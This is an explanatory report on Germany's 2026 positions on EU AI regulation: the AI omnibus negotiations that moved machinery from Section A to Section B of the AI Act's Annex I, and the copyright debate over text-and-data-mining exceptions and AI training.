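# Germany on AI regulation in 2026: lighter rules for industry, stronger copyright

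## The AI Act, EU copyright law and the ministries in Berlin

In 2026 the German government supported fewer duties under EU law for companies using industrial AI, but new copyright duties for AI providers. In April Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to free industrial AI from the EU's AI Act where possible. "Industrial AI" is a political term for AI in machines, factories and industrial products; the Act does not define it. In November his government led fourteen other EU states in asking the European Commission for new copyright law for AI, and proposed that AI providers pay for the content their systems generate. The two positions concern separate bodies of law, which are handled by separate ministries in Berlin.

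### The AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). As a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The EU has since amended it through the AI omnibus, a package that the Commission proposed in 2025 to simplify and delay parts of the Act. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and the package became law in July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

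The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a short list of practices outright. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has covered systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider built them for that purpose or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. High-risk systems are the next category, and companies may sell them only if they meet strict requirements. A further group is subject to transparency rules, under which providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. Everything else counts as minimal risk. Companies must still take some steps to help their staff understand the AI they work with, but CMS's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, describes this category as needing no regulatory intervention.

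The German argument about industry is mostly about the AI Act's high-risk class. *Article 6*, reproduced as amended on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out two ways an AI system can fall into that class.

One route to high-risk classification is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Standard Intelligence's *Risk classification*, a vendor's guide, names its eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people. A provider that relies on it must write down its reasoning before the product goes on sale, and must register the system.

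An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws, and this route matters more to manufacturers. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require an outside body to check the product before sale (a third-party conformity assessment). A safety component is a part that serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. For example, an AI system that keeps a lift door from closing on a passenger is a safety component. Lifts have their own law in Annex I, so the system is high-risk if that law requires an outside check. Software that only helps the lift run more efficiently is not high-risk unless its failure could hurt someone. Much of what politicians call industrial AI is therefore not high-risk.

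Annex I has two sections, and much of the dispute is about which one a product law belongs in. The current list, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, has eleven laws in Section A, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. Section B has nine, which cover cars, motorcycles, tractors, trains, marine equipment, drones, aviation security and machines. The omnibus moved the law on machines, the EU's Machinery Regulation, from Section A to Section B in July 2026.

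The maker of a Section A product, such as the lift-door system, must meet both the high-risk duties and the product law, although one conformity assessment can cover both. For a product in Section B, only the classification rule, a provision on testing in real-world conditions and the AI Act's closing articles apply directly, under Article 2(2). Some of those closing articles amend the product laws. In civil aviation, for example, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it draws up detailed rules. An AI safety part in a tractor can therefore be classified as high-risk even though its maker has almost no duties under the AI Act.

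Section B is clearly lighter in the short run. In the long run, how light it is depends on what the Commission writes into each product law, and according to the recitals to the European Union's amending regulation, matching requirements are expected there "in due course". A company that moves from Section A to Section B avoids a second set of rules, but much of its content may later be added to the product law the company already follows.

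The duties themselves fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* contains twelve of them. The heaviest is that the system must meet the Act's technical requirements. As Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* sets out, these begin with:

- a continuous process for identifying and reducing risks;
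- training and test data that are relevant, representative and of high quality;
- technical documentation that demonstrates compliance;
- automatic logs, kept for at least six months.

Further articles require instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must also set up a quality management system. Before selling the AI system, it must put the system through the conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU product rules. If a fault appears later, the provider must correct it and inform the authorities.

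These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The omnibus postponed both dates because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Even after those dates, a type of system already on the market generally stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. So when Merz made his promise in April 2026, he was arguing about expected costs.

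The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These models can do many tasks and go into many products, so their providers have duties regardless of how the models are later used. Providers must document how they built and tested the model, for the authorities and for companies that build on it. Two further duties in the European Commission's *Article 53* concern copyright, the other half of Germany's policy. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes using state-of-the-art technology to find and respect rightholders' objections to the copying of their works. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models may skip some of the documentation but must meet both copyright duties.

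The Commission published two documents in July 2025 to help with this. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that the code of practice is voluntary, while the template for the training summary is mandatory. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for general-purpose AI models, checks whether a provider has a copyright policy and a training summary, but does not go through the training data work by work, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*. A novelist who believes that a company copied her book unlawfully therefore has to rely on copyright law and, in the end, on the courts.

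### Copyright and the mining exceptions

Copyright law gives authors the reproduction right, the exclusive right to allow or forbid copies of their works. Software nearly always has to copy a text or photograph to analyse it, and most such material is protected even when anyone can open it online. This includes practically every recent photograph, according to Hochschule Kaiserslautern (2021), a German university of applied sciences; texts stay protected until 70 years after the author's death.

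The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) contains two exceptions for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of digital works for information such as patterns, trends and correlations. EU lawmakers included them for legal certainty, assuming that such analysis needed an express exception. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, some scholars argued that the copying involved should not count under copyright law, because the machine does not enjoy or exploit the work as a work.

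Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works in order to mine them for scientific research. Rightholders cannot use a contract or a technical lock to stop researchers from keeping a copy of what they mined, according to *Articles 3-4*, which White and Bogataj Jančič wrote on behalf of two groups that campaign for wider access to knowledge.

The AI dispute centres on Article 4, an exception open to everyone, including companies. The Commission's draft contained only a research exception, and Margoni and Kretschmer trace Article 4 to a late proposal by the Dutch delegation. The provision, reproduced in IPPT's *Article 4*, allows users to copy lawfully accessible works for mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception no longer applies once the rightholder has expressly reserved the use of the work (the opt-out). For material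 online, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of how to opt out.

A directive, unlike a regulation, takes effect through national laws. Germany implemented Article 4 in section 44b of its Copyright Act and Article 3 in section 60d. The justice ministry had set out this division in a discussion draft of January 2020. Raue (2020), in *Die geplanten Text und Data Mining-Schranken (§§ 44b und 60d UrhG-E)*, judged the draft a success but wanted its wording closer to the directive in places. Germany had allowed text and data mining for research since 2018, in return for a payment. The 2021 reform abolished that payment and made commercial mining free as well. Hochschule Kaiserslautern mentioned AI as a likely use at the time. Five years later, the government was proposing that AI providers pay for what their systems produce, but not for the mining.

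If a newspaper puts an article on its website for anyone to read free of charge, section 44b allows a company to copy it for mining without permission or payment. The exception no longer applies if the newspaper has opted out by reserving its rights in a form that software can read, perhaps in the robots.txt file that automated crawlers consult. The company then needs a licence. Rightholders can also opt out collectively through a collecting society, which licenses works for many rightholders and distributes the fees. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, has opted out for its entire repertoire. Article 53 of the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for detecting and obeying such reservations.

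Lawyers still disagree about which forms of reservation count as machine-readable and whether the exceptions cover the training of generative AI at all. De la Vega (2026) notes in *Urheberrecht und KI-Training*, a report for the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the EU has no copyright rules specifically for generative AI. When he wrote in July 2026, the EU's Court of Justice had not yet given its first ruling on the subject, in *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a case referred by a Hungarian court. German courts have meanwhile started to interpret the exceptions themselves.

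There is also a policy argument, made by Staats in *Gesetzliche Regelungsansätze bei KI-Nutzungen urheberrechtlich geschützter Werke*, that opt-outs will make the exception they belong to pointless. Rightholders are paid nothing under the exception, so he expects nearly all of them to opt out once the technical form of the opt-out is settled, after which the exception would hardly ever apply. He wants lawmakers to declare that AI training falls outside the exceptions, so that it would require a licence from the start. Staats sits on the managing board of VG Wort, the collecting society for texts, which would stand to sell such licences, though he writes in a personal capacity. His forecast looks sound for commercial music and publishing, but is weaker for the large amount of web text whose authors have never heard of an opt-out.

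Other German scholars whom Staats cites agree with much of his analysis of the problem but want the opposite solution. Pukas would abolish the opt-out for AI training and give rightholders a statutory claim to payment instead. Hofmann would also abolish the opt-out, but without compensating rightholders.

Any of these systems needs a way to find out what a company copied, and Staats thinks the training summary under Article 53 has too little detail for that. He points to the American settlement between authors and the AI company Anthropic, which came with a database where people can look up individual works. Evidently, a provider can produce such a list when it has to.

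### How the EU makes and changes these laws

Germany cannot change the AI Act or the 2019 copyright directive by itself. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may propose EU legislation. The proposal goes to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Both can amend the proposal, but they must adopt the same text. They usually negotiate it in trilogues, which are closed meetings between negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

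The AI omnibus was largely settled before the Parliament's public vote. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. On 16 June the Parliament adopted the agreed text as a single compromise amendment, and adopted none of the other amendments its members had proposed. The Council of the EU (2026) recorded that the result matched what the institutions had already agreed, and the Council approved it on 29 June. A government that wants to change such a law has to get its changes into the Commission's draft or the Council's negotiating position.

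The time it takes to pass EU legislation varies widely. The omnibus took less than a year from proposal to law. The Commission proposed the AI Act itself in 2021, and Parliament voted on it on 13 March 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The copyright directive was proposed in 2016. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* (2019), its trilogue ended on 13 February 2019 and Parliament approved the text on 26 March; member states then had until 2021 to change their own laws. At that pace, a new copyright directive proposed in 2027 would reach German law around 2032.

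The Commission can settle some details alone through delegated acts, which fill in or adjust a law within limits set by that law. The Parliament and the Council can only object within a fixed period, which under the Machinery Regulation is two months, and either of them can extend it by two more. AI requirements will enter the law on machines through delegated acts, so the move to Section B gives the Commission considerable influence over how light the new rules turn out to be.

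A joint appeal by a group of governments has no legal force. The Commission does not have to make a proposal, or follow the group's ideas if it makes one, and the signatories remain free to vote against the result. Under the EU treaties, the Council can formally request a proposal by simple majority, which takes 14 states, but the Commission may still decline if it gives its reasons.

To pass most laws, the Council needs the support of 55 per cent of member states, which means 15 of 27, and those states must represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A joint appeal from fifteen governments therefore shows the Commission that a proposal could win enough states, though whether it would pass the population test depends on which fifteen they are. The Commission was already considering whether to act when it received the November appeal. In May 2026 it had invited evidence for a review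 of the 2019 directive and for a "targeted" legislative initiative on copyright, as de la Vega reports.

### Who decides in Berlin

Since May 2025, Germany has had a coalition government of the centre-right Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian sister party (CSU) with the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD). Chancellor Merz leads the CDU. Under the German constitution, the chancellor sets the general direction of policy, each minister runs a ministry independently within that direction, and the cabinet settles disputes between ministers. A promise by the chancellor therefore carries weight, but the ministries work out the details.

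The ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation is mainly responsible for the AI Act. Karsten Wildberger, a former chief executive of an electronics retail group, heads it for the CDU. Katherina Reiche, also of the CDU and a former energy executive, is minister for economic affairs and energy, and is responsible for the competitiveness of German industry. Both ministers and the CDU chancellor support the campaign for lighter rules.

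The justice ministry, led by Stefanie Hubig of the SPD, is responsible for copyright law. It drafted sections 44b and 60d and would draft any replacements. Wolfram Weimer, a former journalist and publisher who belongs to no party, is the federal commissioner for culture and the media. His office is attached to the Chancellery, and he works directly under Merz. He represents the cultural sector and the press within the government, but his office does not draft copyright law.

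Germany has one vote in the Council of the EU, so the ministries have to agree on a position before the Council decides. When they cannot, Germany usually abstains. Where a decision needs the support of 55 per cent of member states, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

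## The April 2026 campaign to exempt industrial AI

Friedrich Merz opened the Hannover Messe, the world's largest industrial trade fair, on 19 April 2026. In his speech he promised to push for lighter EU rules on AI and, "where possible", to exempt industrial AI from what he called a regulatory straitjacket. He argued that industrial AI needs more freedom than AI in other areas, such as consumer use, if it is to raise productivity (Rinke and Burger, *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*).

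Some accounts of the speech omit the words "where possible". The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says without any qualifier that Merz was pushing to extricate industrial AI from the straitjacket. heise online's *Chancellor Merz* includes "if possible". The official summary, the German Federal Government's *Hannover Messe creates solutions for the challenges of the future* (2026), covers his remarks on AI and competitiveness but leaves out the promise. With the qualifier, Merz promised only to try. He could hardly have promised more, because other EU governments had already made clear that they opposed the widest version of the idea.

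He argued that Brussels had planned the rules "many years ago", when nobody foresaw how widely companies would use AI. This argument is weak, because the European Parliament had voted on the AI Act only two years earlier, and an unexpectedly wide range of uses could just as well call for more rules. The industry associations had a better argument, that their members were about to be regulated twice.

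Digital minister Karsten Wildberger used that argument at the fair the next day. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, Wildberger (2026) said that the Council's proposal did not go far enough and that high-risk AI systems should not face double requirements, especially in industries that already have their own rules. Merz spoke again that day, to "Made for Germany", a group of more than 100 companies. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*, Merz (2026) said that Germany is among the leading countries in applying AI, above all in industry. He was also open to changing data protection law if companies needed that to use their data. He acknowledged that many people fear losing their jobs to AI.

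### What Germany asked for in Brussels

Germany's position had hardened over the winter. In October 2025, after weeks of negotiation inside the coalition, the government sent the Commission a list of requests more than ten pages long. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, the government asked for a one-year delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties, an end to its fundamental rights impact assessment, and common definitions for terms that the Act and the Machinery Regulation define differently. The article mentions no plan to take product laws out of the Act's direct reach. In February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*, Germany joined France, Italy, Spain, Poland and five other countries in asking the EU to clarify how the Act overlaps with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines.

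By April the debate was about Annex I, the Act's list of product-safety laws. Moving a law from Section A to Section B exempts every product it covers from the Act's direct high-risk duties, but leaves the duties themselves unchanged. The Parliament wanted to do this for all of Section A. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* identifies Amendment 44 as the Parliament amendment that deletes the section and moves its contents into Section B.

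Germany asked for less than that. At a ministers' meeting in Cyprus on 30 April, Markus Richter, state secretary in Wildberger's ministry, recommended moving only "industrial regulation" out of Section A, according to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*. Moving machines but not toys fits the contrast Merz drew in Hanover between industry and consumers.

For products in between, the German position is unclear. Annex I sorts laws by product, not by user, so one law covers radio equipment in both factory robots and baby monitors. It is also unclear whether the German position includes medical devices. The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group in the Parliament to which the CDU and CSU belong, wanted to exempt them too, and heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* reports that Merz shared the group's demands. But Richter's wording does not specify whether a hospital scanner counts as industrial.

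### The double-regulation argument

DIGITALEUROPE, the European association of the digital industries, made industry's fullest case that spring in its *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). Almost fifty associations signed it, including the Federation of German Industries (BDI), the electrical industry's association ZVEI and the digital association Bitkom.

Suppose a company builds an industrial press and wants to add an AI camera that stops the press when someone comes too close. The argument then runs as follows:

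1. The company must already assess the dangers of the press, document its design and show that it complies with the Machinery Regulation, which will also require it to deal with risks from autonomous systems.
2. The camera is a safety component. If the machinery law requires an outside check, the camera is also a high-risk AI system, and the company owes a second set of documents and assessments under the AI Act.
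3. The two sets overlap and may conflict, which makes certification slower.
4. The second set adds little safety, because the machinery law already requires the press to be safe.
5. Any AI requirements that are still missing should therefore go into the machinery law, under the authorities that know the product.

The third step is partly right. The AI Act already has provisions meant to avoid duplication. A manufacturer can build the AI requirements into its existing risk and quality management, and Section A products go through one combined conformity assessment, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. But companies were not using these provisions. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, admitted this in the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a leaked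 paper of 17 April for the member states' ambassadors. Companies did not know how the provisions would work in practice, so they could not rely on them. Industry and its opponents disagree mainly about the fourth step.

### How good industry's evidence is

In its statement, DIGITALEUROPE puts the initial cost of a high-risk AI system at up to €319,000 for a small or medium-sized company, followed by up to €150,000 a year. It also cites an initial cost of €600,000 and says costs on this scale would cut such a company's profits by 30 to 40 per cent.

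The lower figure comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the draft Act. The higher one comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that the study rests on interviews with 23 AI providers. They include the defence company Helsing and the general-purpose model developer Mistral, whose businesses are quite different from making presses.

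The €600,000 also seems to mix one-off and yearly costs. DIGITALEUROPE's director general breaks it down in a reference to her article in *The Parliament* magazine: €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The joint statement also lists the staff cost as annual, so about €400,000 of this "initial" cost would recur every year. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, then adds as much as €150,000 a year, which probably counts some of the same costs twice.

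More importantly, these figures estimate the cost of the AI Act, while the argument is about the cost of its overlap with other rules. A start-up with no quality management system has to build one, whereas a machine builder usually has one it can extend. To demonstrate double regulation, industry would need to show how much a manufacturer spends on doing the same thing twice.

The totals for the whole EU are weaker still. Drawing on a 2021 study, DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025) puts the annual cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion, assuming the Act covers 10 per cent of AI products. The headline on Bonefeld-Dahl's article gives €31 billion, more than nine times as much, and the text doesn't show how that figure was calculated. She repeated it in April, citing "up to 31 billion euros in unnecessary compliance costs", as quoted in Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall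 as key compliance deadline looms*. The joint statement also mentions €500 billion a year, which is DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate for all regulation in the EU, scaled up from a figure for 2014.

Bonefeld-Dahl's most concrete evidence is a single case, a factory where animals kept setting off the safety light barriers at night and stopping production. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects. It gave up the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. The list of requirements included extra technical documentation, evidence on bias, penetration testing and monitoring after sale. If the story is complete, the company dropped a useful product because of paperwork. She does not name the company or say what compliance would have cost. One item on the list, the data protection impact assessment, comes from data protection law, so the company would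 have had to deal with it wherever the Machinery Regulation stood in Annex I.

Industry had a stronger argument about the missing technical standards. A harmonised standard turns a general legal duty, such as "accuracy", into tests engineers can carry out, and a company that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the law. The European standards bodies were running late. A *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus* in the Bundestag's lobby register described the key standards as unlikely before December 2026, four months after the first high-risk duties were due to start. Nobody in the April talks seriously disputed the problem. But late standards are a reason to postpone the duties, not to move them to another law. The Council and the Parliament had already agreed to a postponement, until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

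Roland Busch, chief executive of Siemens, gave the warning that got the most attention. In a Bloomberg interview carried by The Star, he said that most of the company's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden, and that Siemens would put the United States and China first if the EU did not change its rules. All About Industries' *Siemens relies on China for industrial artificial intelligence* gives a softer account of the same interview, reporting that a large portion of the money "could" go to the United States.

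Busch knows Siemens's investment plans, so his warning deserves some weight. But it was conditional, he was asking for a change in the law, and regulation is only one factor in where a company invests. The high-risk duties for products had not yet started to apply. That same week, Siemens launched an AI agent for industrial automation that writes code and configures systems by itself.

Busch's complaint also went beyond the German demand. He attacked the Data Act, an EU law on access to data from connected products, and called it "complete nonsense" to treat machine data like personal data. Moving product laws within Annex I would change neither the Data Act nor data protection law. On the day Bloomberg published the interview, Merz thanked Busch, as a founder of "Made for Germany", for more than €800 billion in investment pledges for Germany. Those pledges cover far more than AI, so they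 don't contradict Busch, but they make it harder to read his warning as a sign that companies in general are moving investment out of Germany.

Siemens kept pressing its case during the talks. A spokesperson told Politico that the reform had to deliver on "stopping double regulation", Bracy reports. heise online names Siemens and Bosch as companies the exemption was meant to protect.

Some support came from outside the associations. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, written by Hacker, Kilian and Costas and published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, recommended treating Section A laws more like those in Section B. It drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. This evidence is enough to show that companies find the overlap confusing, but not how much it costs them. The study is also not fully independent of the other evidence,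 since Kilian co-wrote the study behind the €600,000 figure.

The evidence makes a good case for more time and clearer guidance, but a much weaker one for removing industrial products from the Act's direct scope.

### The case for keeping one set of rules

Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped negotiate the original AI Act for the Parliament, warned that a complete move would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics", one for each law then in Section A. A company that sells the same image-recognition software to makers of lifts, toys and medical devices now has one set of AI requirements to learn. After a complete move it might have three, introduced at different times and under different authorities. A company that makes only presses would simply benefit, but for the software supplier, a reform meant to end double regulation would add to it.

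The TÜV association, which represents German inspection and certification companies, made a similar point about patchwork rules. It also expected a long regulatory vacuum, because products would leave the AI Act's direct duties at once and the product laws would catch up years later. Its members earn money by testing products, so they have an interest in what the law requires them to test. The Cypriot presidency had no such interest, but in the Council of the European Union's paper of 17 April it also expected products such as machines, toys and medical devices to escape most of the high-risk rules for years.

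How much that matters depends on whether product law already covers the risks of AI. According to the same paper, the AI Act adds to product law without repeating it, because it deals with bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency.

A light barrier stops the machine whenever anything breaks its beam, whereas the factory's AI camera has learned from examples what a person looks like. If those examples included few people who were crouching or wearing dark clothes, the camera may fail to stop the machine for them, and an inspector who tests it with someone standing upright will not notice. The AI Act requires representative training data for this reason. Machinery law also requires the finished machine to be safe, and a careful inspector might find the fault, but this general duty doesn't necessarily lead anyone to look at the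 training data. The "bias evidence" that helped to end the project was therefore directly relevant to safety in this case.

The objection about surveillance of workers is weaker. A camera beside a machine films the people who work there, but AI systems meant for monitoring workers can be high-risk under the employment heading in Annex III, and no one proposed to move that heading. Data protection law would also continue to apply. If a camera is sold purely as a safety device, its maker would no longer have a duty under the AI Act to consider fundamental rights. The presidency thought that fundamental rights might not be relevant for machinery, and offered to let manufacturers skip risks that their system plainly does not pose.

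The Social Democrats, Merz's coalition partner, also objected. Their lawmakers wrote to German members of the European Parliament urging them to oppose the exemptions, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*. They feared inconsistent rules and less protection, particularly for consumers. The consumer argument is a good one against the Parliament's plan, which included toys, but weaker against Richter's version, which would have left the rules for consumer products unchanged.

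Industry's answer to most of this, made by Bonefeld-Dahl, was that machines, medical devices and radio equipment already come under the world's strictest rules for their sectors, and that lawmakers could close any gaps by adjusting those rules. Section B allows that, so a transfer would not have left AI in machines permanently unregulated. She also wrote that there had been "no red flags in these sectors to date". That is limited evidence, because AI safety functions are still new in many factories and have had little chance to fail, and by her own account the factory camera never went into use.

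Industry wanted proof of harm before companies had to pay for extra checks, while opponents of the exemption wanted the checks in place before products were sold. The opponents have the better case for software that decides whether an industrial press stops, since the first proof of harm could be a serious injury. Their case for heavy duties is much weaker for the many industrial AI systems that have no safety function, but most of those were never in the high-risk class.

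### The Council and the Parliament in April

The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The vote covered a whole package, which also postponed the high-risk duties and banned "nudifier" apps, which generate fake naked images of real people. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who led on the file for the civil liberties committee, presented the package as a compromise that at least the centrist parties could accept, in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The vote is therefore little guide to how many members wanted the transfer for its own sake, and by the end of April Benifei was openly looking for alternatives to it.

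The member states' ambassadors had agreed the Council's own mandate on 13 March. At a meeting on 1 April and in written comments afterwards, governments gave the presidency their views on the Parliament's plan, which the presidency summed up as "no support in the Council" for such a radical change. Agence Europe names Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary among the opponents. Those seven have about 22 per cent of the EU's population, and opponents need more than 35 per cent to block a law on population grounds, so resistance to the full transfer must have gone well beyond them.

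Spain had joined Germany in February in asking for clarity on machinery. It evidently saw the same problem but wanted a different solution. Its digital minister, Óscar López, said, "Spain is in favour of simplification, but not deregulation."

An early offer from the Council did not satisfy the Parliament's negotiators, who had set out their own arguments in an unofficial paper, according to Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026). In its paper of 17 April the presidency then proposed a package of five changes that would reduce duplication and leave Section A as it was:

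- The Commission could switch off particular AI Act requirements for a product if its own law gave equal or better protection.
- The Commission would have to publish guidelines by August 2027 on how to combine the procedures under the two laws.
- A narrower definition of "safety component" would exclude AI that only makes a product more efficient or convenient.
- Manufacturers would not have to examine risks that their AI system clearly does not pose.
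- A manufacturer that could certify a product itself, by following harmonised standards, would keep that option when it added AI.

This was a serious answer to the double-regulation argument, because the first change targets cases where two laws require the same thing and leaves the AI Act in force where they don't. But manufacturers would get relief one requirement at a time, after the Commission had agreed that the protection was equivalent, whereas a transfer to Section B would bring relief immediately.

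The presidency also asked the ambassadors how much further they would go if the Parliament refused. Option A was the package alone. Option B added work on common standards and testing. Option C also limited which risks counted, with machinery and radio equipment in mind. Option D went furthest by moving some laws, such as the Machinery Regulation, to Section B. The Council was therefore considering Germany's demand, at least for machines, two days before Merz spoke in Hanover.

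The ambassadors were due to discuss the options on 22 April. The next day, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and were knowingly heading for open conflict with the Parliament. Wildberger had complained three days earlier that the Council was not going far enough.

The negotiators met on 28 April and gave up after 12 hours (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026). A journalist quoted by Bracy said the talks broke down around 2 a.m. over the move from Section A to Section B. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish EPP member who led on the file with McNamara, said the Council needed to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called the outcome "a German EPP coup together with the far right". Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky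 accused Merz of holding European lawmaking hostage.

"Coup" is an odd word for a position that 569 members had voted for, but the Greens had a point about who the delay would hurt. Without a deal, the high-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, would start on 2 August 2026, a year before those for products. By holding out for manufacturers, the EPP risked making other companies comply within three months and without finished standards. The ban on nudifier apps was also held up because it was part of the same package.

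In March, DIGITALEUROPE had proposed avoiding this by having the EU pass the postponement separately and argue about the rest afterwards, as it had done with its sustainability reporting rules in 2025. Lawmakers kept the two together. That left the EPP with leverage, since the Council needed an agreement before August, but a long blockade would also hurt companies the EPP wanted to help.

Richter made his recommendation in Cyprus the day after the talks collapsed, and described it as a search for "a good compromise". The recommendation was close to Option D, which kept most of Section A and gave German machine builders what they wanted. On 5 May Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the file, said she was "very confident" that the next round would succeed. The negotiators met again on 6 May and reached a deal the next day. The deal moved the Machinery Regulation to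 Section B and left the other eleven laws in Section A.

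## What the May 2026 deal changed for machines, and what Berlin asked for next

The deal of 7 May 2026 exempted machines from the direct application of the AI Act, as German machine builders had wanted. It also obliged the Commission to write most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into machinery law by August 2028. How much manufacturers gain therefore depends mainly on how the Commission writes those requirements.

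### How the two sides reached a deal

The Parliament gave up on moving eleven of the twelve laws in Section A of Annex I, and the Council agreed to move the twelfth, on machinery. The Cypriot presidency had listed that move as Option D in April. Makers of products under the other eleven laws instead got most of the measures against duplication that the presidency had proposed.

Both sides were short of time because the duties for sensitive uses were due to start on 2 August. The ban on nudifier apps in the same package had also become urgent. Köver (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that users of the chatbot Grok created millions of sexualised deepfakes within a few days early in the year.

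Germany claimed much of the credit. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Tag der Industrie*, Merz (2026) said on 23 June that persuading the other member states to remove machinery from the Act had taken considerable effort. He was speaking to industrialists, which gave him good reason to make the effort sound large, and he did not name the governments he had persuaded.

Judging by population, this smaller demand was probably never as isolated as the Parliament's. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland had all signed the February request for clarity on machinery. Together they have about two thirds of the EU's population, just over the 65 per cent that most laws need in the Council, although they would still have needed ten more states. France's support mattered a great deal, because the other four have only about half the EU's population. But signing a request for clarity doesn't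 show that France wanted the transfer itself.

### The adopted law and its dates

The Parliament and the Council signed the omnibus on 8 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed them.

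The recitals to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describe these changes as simplification that leaves the level of protection unchanged. BDS Bayern's guide for companies, *Die KI-Verordnung nach dem KI-Omnibus* (2026), warns that the need to act has only been postponed. This is accurate for most products, but the duties for machines are also moving to a different law.

### How machinery left the Act's direct reach

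The transfer works in five steps, all of them in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation:

1. The omnibus deletes machinery from Section A of Annex I and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B.
2. An AI safety component in a machine can still count as high-risk, because the classification rule in Article 6(1) continues to apply. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly.
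3. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the health and safety requirements for machines. (The AI Act's list of sensitive uses is also called Annex III, but the two have nothing to do with each other.)
4. These delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, the day on which the high-risk duties start for the products still in Section A.
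5. Until technical standards exist for the new machinery requirements, a manufacturer can follow the standards written for the AI Act, and the authorities will presume that its AI system complies.

An online guide to the law, *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, concludes that the protection "is not dropped, it is relocated", which fairly describes what lawmakers intended. The Commission must carry over the Act's technical requirements, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. It must also carry over the rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

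Germany got machinery into Section B of Annex I, as it wanted, but under much tighter conditions than the other industries there. For machinery, the Commission has a deadline, a list of articles and an instruction to ensure protection "consistent" with the AI Act. In civil aviation, it only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules, and it has no deadline.

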